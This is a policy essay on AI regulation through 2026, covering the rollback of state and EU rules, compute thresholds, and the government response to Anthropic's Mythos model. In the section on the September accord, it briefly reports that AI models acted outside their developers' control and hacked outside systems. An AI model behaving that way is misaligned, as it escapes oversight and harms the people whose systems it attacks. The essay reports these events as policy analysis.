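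The new law mostly gives people information and a chance to object. According to 葉's report, a company must tell people before it uses AI in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the AI's role. People can also correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will have 60 days to fix most violations before facing a penalty.

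Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower than the old one but still significant in practice. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is more positive. Someone refused a job may well find an explanation and an appeal more useful than a company's internal efforts to avoid discrimination. But those efforts could have prevented unfair decisions that the applicant would never have noticed, and the new law relies much more on people to complain.

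Companies are still asking for more time. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final regulations and the first duties. The Colorado attorney general's office had kept the January start date in its October draft, but promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind the office later. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit, so the law may have little immediate effect even if it starts on time.

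### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a large tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

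Senators' support for state AI laws was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the main Senate sponsor of the proposed ban on those laws, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. The vote still showed that the Senate would not pass a ban in that form, with no federal rules to replace the state ones. Supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again.

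Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and states that had them could lose some broadband money. Colorado's law was the only one named in the order. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the states' laws stayed in force unless a court blocked or legislators changed them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

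In 2026, proposals to override state AI laws began to include concessions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws for three years instead of ten. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senators were discussing a stricter deal by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws but require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of an unsafe model, though its decision could be challenged in court. The negotiators had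 not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. If Congress passed such a law, it could override California's SB 53 and still give Californians stronger protection.

No such law passed before the November elections, although warnings that AI could threaten humanity had put the subject high on the agenda. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) reported that only one had a plausible chance of passing before the elections, a fairly weak measure on electricity costs.

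### The White House Accord and the next Congress

The Trump administration preferred an agreement with AI companies. On September 29, 2026, after a summer of alarm about what new models could do, it announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

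The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to in early December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, long before anyone outside the company had examined a model.

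In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would ban AI far beyond human ability and systems that show listed warning signs, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal AI department. It has not become law. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again called for a pause in early December, describing AI as a "national emergency", Newsweek reported.

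Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that Democratic control of both chambers of Congress from January could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, although AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Trump can still veto what they pass. Smith also connects the election to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares in the days that followed. If investors sold because they expected stricter rules, the prospect of regulation helped cause the fall. So if AI laws follow, their timing alone won't show that the fall led to them.

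### Why governments retreated

The table rates how well the dates and stated reasons support five explanations for these retreats. The ratings are judgments, and more than one explanation can apply to the same case.

| Retreat | Lower expectations of AI | Change of governing party | Industry pressure | Foreign competition | Missing standards or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | None | None | Strong | Weak | None |
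| Revocation of Order 14110 | None | Strong | Some | Strong | None |
| Colorado's delay and replacement | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Some |
| The EU's delay | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Attempts to override state laws | None | Some | Strong | Strong | None |

Two of the delays coincided with slumps in expectations for AI, but both were planned before the slumps, so their timing is weak evidence that disappointment with AI made governments lose interest in regulation. Colorado's legislators postponed their law in August 2025, when users were complaining about GPT-5, but Polis had asked for a delay in May and called the special session on August 6, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. The European Commission proposed its delay on November 19, 2025, the day before the Nasdaq reached its low for that autumn. However, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on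 the omnibus, traces the omnibus to a call by EU leaders for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and the Commission finished collecting evidence for its wider package in mid-October 2025, before share prices started to fall.

The reasons officials gave also rest on the expectation that AI will matter a great deal. Trump wanted the United States to dominate AI, and the Council wanted Europe to compete in it. An official who thought AI was mostly hype would have little reason to fear falling behind. High expectations can therefore lead governments to adopt safety rules, because a powerful technology could do great harm, or to weaken them, because it could make a country rich.

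This is strong evidence against the simple hype account, in which rules are safe until expectations collapse. It is less informative about a real collapse, which could reduce either the demand for rules or, if Banner is right, the opposition to them.

A change of party best explains why Executive Order 14110 was revoked, because Republicans had promised before the election to revoke it. It explains little in the states. Newsom vetoed a bill from his own party and then signed a related one, and Democrats controlled Colorado's government throughout. In Brussels, Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed the delay, but the European Parliament moved to the right in the 2024 elections, which probably made it easier to find a majority for simplification.

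Every rule faced industry pressure, including those that survived, so pressure alone can't explain which rules fell. The pressure also grew with the boom, as Banner would predict for a rising market. In August 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI.

The European case suggests how lobbying can succeed after an initial refusal. In early July 2025, more than 40 large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In August, the standards bodies missed their second deadline, and in November the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The companies had been asking all along, and officials who cared only about competitiveness could have agreed in July. The missed deadline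 gave the Commission a practical reason to agree.

Missing standards explain well why the EU delayed the duties it did, because the postponed chapter was the one that depended on them. They don't explain why it also eased the rules for medium-sized firms and weakened the duty to train staff. The Commission decided against a formal impact assessment, arguing that its changes were technical and left no real alternatives to compare. That is hard to accept for a 16-month delay, which it could at least have compared with a shorter one, or with starting on time and not fining companies for gaps caused by the missing standards.

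Competition with China, the most common argument in Washington for loosening AI rules, doesn't explain the timing well. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, and investors panicked about it a week later. Republicans had promised to revoke the order six months before the release. The Senate later rejected the override of state AI laws despite the same argument. Competition with China probably made politicians more willing to listen to companies without determining when they would act or what they could pass.

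For Colorado, the simplest explanation is that the law never had firm majority support. The governor had doubts when he signed it, businesses fought it for two years, and legislators could postpone it before anyone depended on its protection. Trump's order and xAI's lawsuit added pressure near the end, after the state had already delayed the law.

### Orders, statutes and promises

The executive order was the easiest to undo because revoking it took only Trump's signature, while the EU needed eight months and the agreement of two institutions to postpone part of a statute. A president who opposes Trump's own order against state AI laws could revoke it just as easily in January 2029.

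Statutes that require less have had fewer setbacks so far. California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report what many already did voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed it. The high-risk chapter of the AI Act and Colorado's original law would have made thousands of ordinary businesses change how they used AI, and both ran into trouble before their duties began. A modest law may last longer because it threatens fewer people, which is a reason not to judge a law's success by whether it survives.

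It is hard to tell when a voluntary commitment has ended. Seven companies made safety promises to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nobody had to revoke them when the government changed. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later used public information to grade how well companies had kept such promises. The average score was about half the possible marks, though some companies may have done more in private. Compliance with the 2026 accord could be easier to check, since it is clear whether a company has hired an auditor, but a company that misses the deadline faces no legal penalty.

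It is too early to calculate a reliable hazard of repeal for AI statutes. By early December 2026, the AI Act had been law for about 2.5 years, SB 53 for 1.2 and the RAISE Act for 1.0, and Colorado's original law had lasted 2.0 years before the state replaced it. If the replacement counts as a repeal, the average hazard is

1 ÷ (2.5 + 2.0 + 1.2 + 1.0) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 percent a year. But with a single repeal in fewer than seven years of combined experience, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent a year to more than 50. If Colorado's replacement counts as a revision, the estimate drops to zero.

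Few AI rules anywhere are more than three years old. China's interim measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, are among the exceptions. In Ragusa's study of American laws, the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment. If AI statutes follow the same pattern, the risk of repeal for SB 53 will peak around 2035.

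## What capability surprises do to existing rules

If SB 53 lasts until 2035, it will apply to models that lawmakers could not have described in 2025. Some of the changes in between will be capability surprises, which are AI results that are clearly earlier or stronger than most forecasters or lawmakers expected.

After a capability surprise, a rule's terms may no longer match the systems that worry people. The surprise can also prompt lawmakers to strengthen the rule, or give opponents a reason to argue for dropping it, usually because a foreign rival seems to be catching up. ChatGPT led the EU to strengthen its draft AI Act. DeepSeek's R1 undermined an assumption behind several AI laws and gave their opponents a new argument.

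### ChatGPT and the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems as high-risk based on the purpose for which companies sold them. This suited products with a single use, but a large language model can write a poem or rank job applicants, depending on what the user asks for. The proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, although OpenAI had been selling access to a large language model, GPT-3, since 2020.

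National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested leaving general-purpose systems mostly outside the law. In May 2022 France, the next chair, suggested that developers of general-purpose systems meet some of the high-risk requirements if their systems could serve a high-risk purpose. The Council adopted a version of the French proposal on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left the Commission to decide later how the requirements would apply.

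The European Parliament had not yet voted on the AI Act, so it could still respond to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it adopted separate duties for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The duties would apply however customers used the models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. In December negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

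| | Proposal of April 2021 | Final law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What determines a company's duties | The purpose of the system | The purpose of the system, and separately the abilities of the underlying model |
| General-purpose models | No specific duties | Developers document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data |
| The most capable models | No specific duties | Developers also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft |
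| Enforcement against model developers | None | The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

ChatGPT increased attention to AI more than it advanced AI capabilities. OpenAI had offered similar models to programmers for months, but few legislators had tried them. The surprise had such a large effect partly because Parliament was still writing its version of the law and could add a chapter without reopening a finished one.

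### Lines drawn in computation

For the new chapter, negotiators chose to identify the most capable models with a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

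Computation is only a stand-in for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested from experts after his veto, argues that a useful threshold has to be a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure.

DeepSeek showed how much a threshold could miss. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) active at any moment, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The model underlying R1 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

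6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. Turning V3 into R1 took much less training than the original run, yet R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Some of R1's ability may have come from larger models, since OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. A threshold that counts only the compute used to train a model would also miss ability gained this way.

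Training also gets more efficient every year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would, 27 months later, need

10^26 × (1/2)^(27/8) ≈ 0.96 × 10^25.

By January 2026, a developer could have built a model of the same ability without crossing even the European line. That estimate is uncertain, because reaching this point would take about 17 months at the fastest halving time in the study's range (five months) and nearly four years at the slowest (14 months).

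Developers can also shift computation from training to the moment when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts. The AI Act's threshold and the one in Biden's order count training alone. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough measure of ability that includes both, by adding their logarithms with suitable weights. With equal weights, chosen here only to keep the arithmetic simple, these two models would come out level:

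| | Training operations | Operations per answer | Sum of logarithms (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10^26 | 10^15 | 26 + 15 = 41 |
| Model B | 10^24 | 10^17 | 24 + 17 = 41 |

Model B stays far below every legal threshold. Its developer saves nearly 10^26 operations in training but uses nearly 10^17 more on each answer, so the extra operations cancel the saving after about a billion answers. ChatGPT was receiving more than two billion messages a day in 2025, so OpenAI would use up the saving within a day. A criminal group or spy agency that needed only a million difficult answers would use far less computation overall. On these numbers, a training threshold works best for companies with a mass market and worst for small groups with a few demanding tasks.

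Compute thresholds still cover the leading developers, because those developers keep using more computation to train their models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training computation for the most advanced models doubles about every six months. At that rate, it would have doubled five times, a 32-fold increase, in the two and a half years since the EU adopted the AI Act. The capable models that fall below the thresholds mostly match, at lower cost, what the leading models could do a year or two earlier. How much this matters depends on the danger. An older hacking model may do little damage if defenders already have better models, but help with building a biological weapon would be as dangerous from an old model as from a new one.

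Each law allows for changes to its line, but by a different route.

| Law | Line | Who can move it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Still 10^25 in September 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The commerce secretary | Never moved before Trump revoked the order |
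| SB 53 | 10^26 | The California legislature | First official recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |

As written, the AI Act is the most flexible of the three. The Commission can place a model below the compute threshold under the stricter duties if its abilities match those of models above it. Biden's order, as published in the Federal Register (2023), required the commerce secretary to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis". The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 threshold, but had not finalized it when the order ended. California's technology department must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, according to National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) gives the deadline for the first recommendations.

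SB 53 became law eight months after R1's release made clear what was possible with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, yet legislators set the compute threshold thirty times higher. They also limited the heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That spares small companies, but a small company with a very efficient method would avoid those duties even if it crossed the threshold.

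### DeepSeek and the argument from competition

DeepSeek changed what politicians said about AI rules more than it changed the rules. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order a week before DeepSeek's R1 model set off a market panic. When the panic came, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that R1 showed the president had been right. In March 2025, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrowing and asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state AI laws. Two months later, the House voted to override those laws.

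This is a well-documented case of opponents using a surprise to argue against safety rules, but they gained very little from it. Sacks was defending a decision already made, and the Senate rejected the override. Opponents may have had a success in Europe, though little besides the date connects it with DeepSeek. In February 2025, two weeks after the panic, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to help people sue over harm caused by AI. The proposal had been stuck for more than two years, and the Commission explained that governments and Parliament were unlikely to agree on it.

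The restrictions that followed R1 concerned China. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app within days, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. In April 2025, the United States began requiring a license to sell the H20, an Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier limits, to China, but in July it said it would allow the sales. These measures addressed privacy, spying and military rivalry, and none required testing models for dangerous abilities.

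### How large a jump Mythos was

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Those organizations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software through a program called Project Glasswing.

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined both skills. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about exploits, into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

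The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organizations disclosed 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and the organizations might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on older models. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws came mainly from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

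People who followed these tests had some warning. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and called it "a step up" in a field already improving rapidly (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). On Epoch AI's trend, a model this good at writing exploits would have arrived around November 2026, about seven months later than Mythos Preview did. That is still a long time in lawmaking, only slightly less than the EU took to pass its AI omnibus.

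### From Mythos to the June order

The newsletter Superintelligence reported in May that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. In Britain, the National Health Service was hiding hundreds of its public code repositories, citing Mythos. The White House was drafting an executive order, but Trump called off the signing on May 21. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, he pulled the draft amid concern that it could hurt American competitiveness.

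Mythos had therefore strengthened the case for a rule, but fear of foreign competition nearly stopped it. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the order that Trump signed on June 2 set the limit at 30. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes this as a compromise between officials concerned with national security and officials opposed to regulation.

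The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a strong connection to Mythos, though it doesn't name the model. Most of the order concerns defending computer systems, and it defines the models it covers by their hacking ability. Mondaq calls Mythos and a specialized version of GPT-5.5 the catalyst for the order. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) likewise describes the risk as models that find unknown flaws and exploit them with little human help.

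Ten days later, on June 12, the government went much further. The Commerce Department, citing national security, imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for the general public. Anthropic had just launched both models, and it disabled them for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). On June 26, the government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). By July 1, it had cleared both models after a security review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

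OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that June, at the government's request, until officials approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls left the system voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but OpenAI's announcement supports its account of GPT-5.6, although the announcement doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear.

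### The link to the September accord

Mythos came before the White House Accord, but there is much less evidence that Mythos led to the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as a response to a run of safety failures. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. These failures involved models acting outside their developers' control, whereas the worry about Mythos in April had been that people would use it to attack others.

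The two documents also differ in content. The June order provides for early government access to models with unusual hacking ability. The accord, as Mascellino (2026) summarizes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, concerns internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. If Mythos had been the main reason for the accord, it would probably cover hacking or access more.

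Mythos could plausibly have contributed to the accord indirectly. After the export controls, a company might have preferred an accord based on self-policing to more decisions like the one in June. But nobody involved appears to have given this as a reason, and the companies had other reasons, including public anger and the possibility of new laws. The available evidence ties Mythos closely to the June order but shows only that it came before the accord.

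### Rules written early and rules already repealed

The 2021 version of the AI Act was written while expectations for AI were low. Because AI was expected to change, the draft let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within eight areas, such as employment and policing. The Commission could not have created duties for general-purpose models. If the EU had adopted that text in 2022, it would have needed a new law to deal with ChatGPT, and the companies that opposed strict duties in 2023 could have avoided them by blocking that law.

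Low expectations can also lead lawmakers to overestimate how long a compute threshold will remain useful. Lawmakers did expect the thresholds to need changing, since all three laws provide for updates. But as of September 2026, the EU still had not changed its threshold, despite the release of R1 and two years of models that reason at length.

When Mythos appeared, the United States had already revoked the federal rule that came closest to dealing with it. Executive Order 14110 had required developers to report their safety tests, including any on "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits". According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the June order closely mirrors the requirement that Trump had removed. However, the two differ in force and in other ways.

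| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that reach a classified level of hacking ability |
| What developers do | Report their training plans, security measures and test results | Give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Force | Mandatory | Voluntary, and not a basis for mandatory licensing |
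| Who decides which models count | The commerce secretary | The director of the National Security Agency |

The new order gives officials the model itself, not just a report on it. It also avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold by testing for the ability that worries people. But the test is classified, so outsiders can't check it, and it covers only hacking, while the old order also covered biological weapons and models that could copy themselves.

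It is hard to say how much harm the gap between the two orders did. The old reporting duty might have made no difference with Mythos, because Anthropic announced the danger itself and the government still had a center that tested models. The duty could have mattered with a developer that preferred to keep quiet.

The lack of a settled procedure did clearer harm. Officials used export controls, which restrict foreign access, and as a result American customers lost the models too. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw this as further evidence that companies and the public needed a more stable system. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to release it.

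Improvising let the government block two models and clear them again in less than three weeks, which no legislature could have done. But the same freedom would also let officials favor one company over another, and outsiders could not easily tell. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review.

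### Whether surprises change anyone's mind

One could argue, with a good deal of evidence, that a surprise mostly speeds up what governments already wanted to do. The Council had been working on general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order long before R1. Even the June order kept to the administration's preference for voluntary measures, and its main subject, protecting American computer systems, was already a Republican priority.

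The reply works less well for the details. In December 2022 the Council planned to adapt its high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, but the final law has a separate chapter for them with its own duties and enforcer, so the design changed as well as the speed. France's position also seems to have changed. It led the effort to cover general-purpose systems in 2022 but resisted binding duties in 2023, after Mistral had given it an AI company to protect. The evidence for this shift is limited, because France was chairing the Council when it led that effort, and the chair drafts compromises for all members. The 2022 text may not have been what France itself wanted.

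The export controls are the hardest case to reconcile with the reply. After opposing restrictions on American AI companies for 17 months, the administration stopped Anthropic from selling its best models. The two had been in a legal fight since February, so hostility to the company may explain part of this, but it doesn't explain why officials also asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, to hold back GPT-5.6.

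Whether a surprise leads governments to tighten or loosen rules may depend on who produces it. When a Chinese company released R1, American politicians responded mainly by talking about competition. After an American company announced Mythos, concern about competition shortened the review period but didn't prevent the order. If a Chinese company had announced Mythos first, demand for safety testing in the United States might have been much weaker.

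## When to pass AI safety rules and how to write them

People who want AI safety rules have to choose a strategy without being able to predict the next surprise or the next crash. Some would pass whatever they can while the public is paying attention. Others would wait until the dangers are clearer, prepare now for a later opportunity, or save their main effort for a crash, when the industry is weaker. These strategies overlap, but they lead to different decisions about a flawed bill that could pass today.

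### Acting while attention is high

The argument for acting at the peak has three premises. Policy windows are rare and close quickly. Laws tend to stay in force after attention fades. And legislatures can repair a flawed law later, so a flawed law is better than none.

The evidence on persistence supports the second premise for statutes, although enforcement often weakens before the text does. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, made an unusually specific forecast of the window for legislation in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026). He expected Congress to pass nothing on AI before the November elections, because Democrats could get at least as good a deal afterwards. He expected a window to open early in 2027, when members of the new Congress would want something to show voters, and to close late that year, as presidential candidates started using AI to attack their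 rivals. He has been right about Congress so far. But he expected little from the government before the elections except deadlock and lawsuits, and did not foresee the June order, the export controls or the September accord.

Advocates faced such a choice in 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* discusses a bill that would have started building federal capacity to oversee AI, but would also have stopped states from strengthening their laws on the most advanced models. Leicht thought the trade was worthwhile because waiting for a Democratic Congress would mean delay. Democrats have now won both chambers, so those who preferred to wait may get a better bill if President Trump signs it.

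Hurrying is risky because a weak law can use up the window for passing a better one. When Congress was considering a bill on chatbots, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* warned that passing it would let politicians say they had acted while leaving harder problems, such as cybersecurity and lost jobs, unresolved. Advocates can also ask for too much. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that the window after ChatGPT's release was too small for everything policy groups tried to get through it.

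Supporters can reply that a modest law is something to build on, but whether legislatures improve their early laws is less certain. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* predicted that the EU AI Act would be difficult to amend. The EU in fact amended it in eight months, but mainly to postpone it, which shows that a law that is easy to amend can be weakened as easily as improved.

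The advice to act at the peak also assumes that someone can recognize a peak. Americans paid more attention to AI in 2025 than in 2023, when many people thought the time to act had come. In practice, the advice means acting whenever there is an opportunity to pass rules, even if a bigger one might follow.

### Waiting until the dangers are clearer

People who would rather wait believe that lawmakers don't yet know what to regulate, that they will find out by watching, and that they will still be able to act once they know. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports this with the idea of a real option from finance, which is the right to make an investment without the obligation to do so. For example, an oil company that leases a field can see whether the price of oil rises before it pays for a well. The lease is valuable partly because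 the company can avoid drilling a well that would lose money. Similarly, a legislature that has not yet passed a law can still choose whether to pass it.

In his July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Leicht applies the argument for waiting to AI. He thinks the crucial details of a comprehensive law depend on how the technology works, such as whether AI's abilities come mostly from large training runs or from letting a finished model reason for longer. The EU AI Act and SB 1047 targeted the methods of the day, which then changed. Leicht would start with transparency, whistleblower protection and outside testing, which are useful whatever methods developers adopt, and leave comprehensive regulation for later. He opposed a moratorium on state laws because governments might need to act at any time.

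But lawmakers may not learn in time, for reasons Leicht himself gives. Early signs are unreliable. The same chips can train or run a model, so the location of computing power is little help in predicting which methods will succeed. Developers also sometimes reveal a breakthrough only when they release a product. Evidence of actual harm is more reliable but can come too late, because AI systems might fall just short of a dangerous ability for months until a minor improvement gives it to all of them.

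David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent", he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, can be used to argue for regulating early, while control is easier, or for waiting until the harms are better understood.

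Collingridge himself advised against waiting. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work. He recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, and called the cost of correcting a mistaken one its "control cost". When that cost was unknown in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because society loses less if it has to abandon them. He was suspicious of technologies that require long lead times, huge units, a lot of capital and specialized infrastructure. The largest AI data centers fit much of that description. His advice suggests that lawmakers should pass modest rules early and make them easy to revise.

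Regulators have also done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that rich democracies have controlled many new risks well, particularly when the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. For example, a new factory process may emit pollutants that chemists already understand. Regulators often fail in their first attempt or two and then catch up, as they did with car exhaust. Catching up is good enough only if the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible. The article also lists kinds of risk that are harder to manage, and AI poses two of them because its capabilities are broad and poorly defined and its risks depend on how people respond to it.

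### When the technology is harder to undo than the law

The value of waiting depends on which decision is irreversible. According to an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, the economists Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced quasi-option value in 1974. It is the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible action. This is a reason to delay a law if passing it is irreversible, but if spreading a technology through the economy is irreversible, it is a reason to delay the technology, which may require a law.

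*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the second case mathematically. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society can gradually adopt the technology more widely.

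In the authors' numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t years without one, the odds have fallen to

0.25 × e^(−0.05t).

After 20 years this is 0.092, which is a probability of about 8 percent. A sector should adopt the new technology if the damage it would do in a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output, is below a limit L:

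L = 1 + (r − n) × [(1 − 1/Q) ÷ (0.025 × p) − 1 ÷ (Q × (r − m))].

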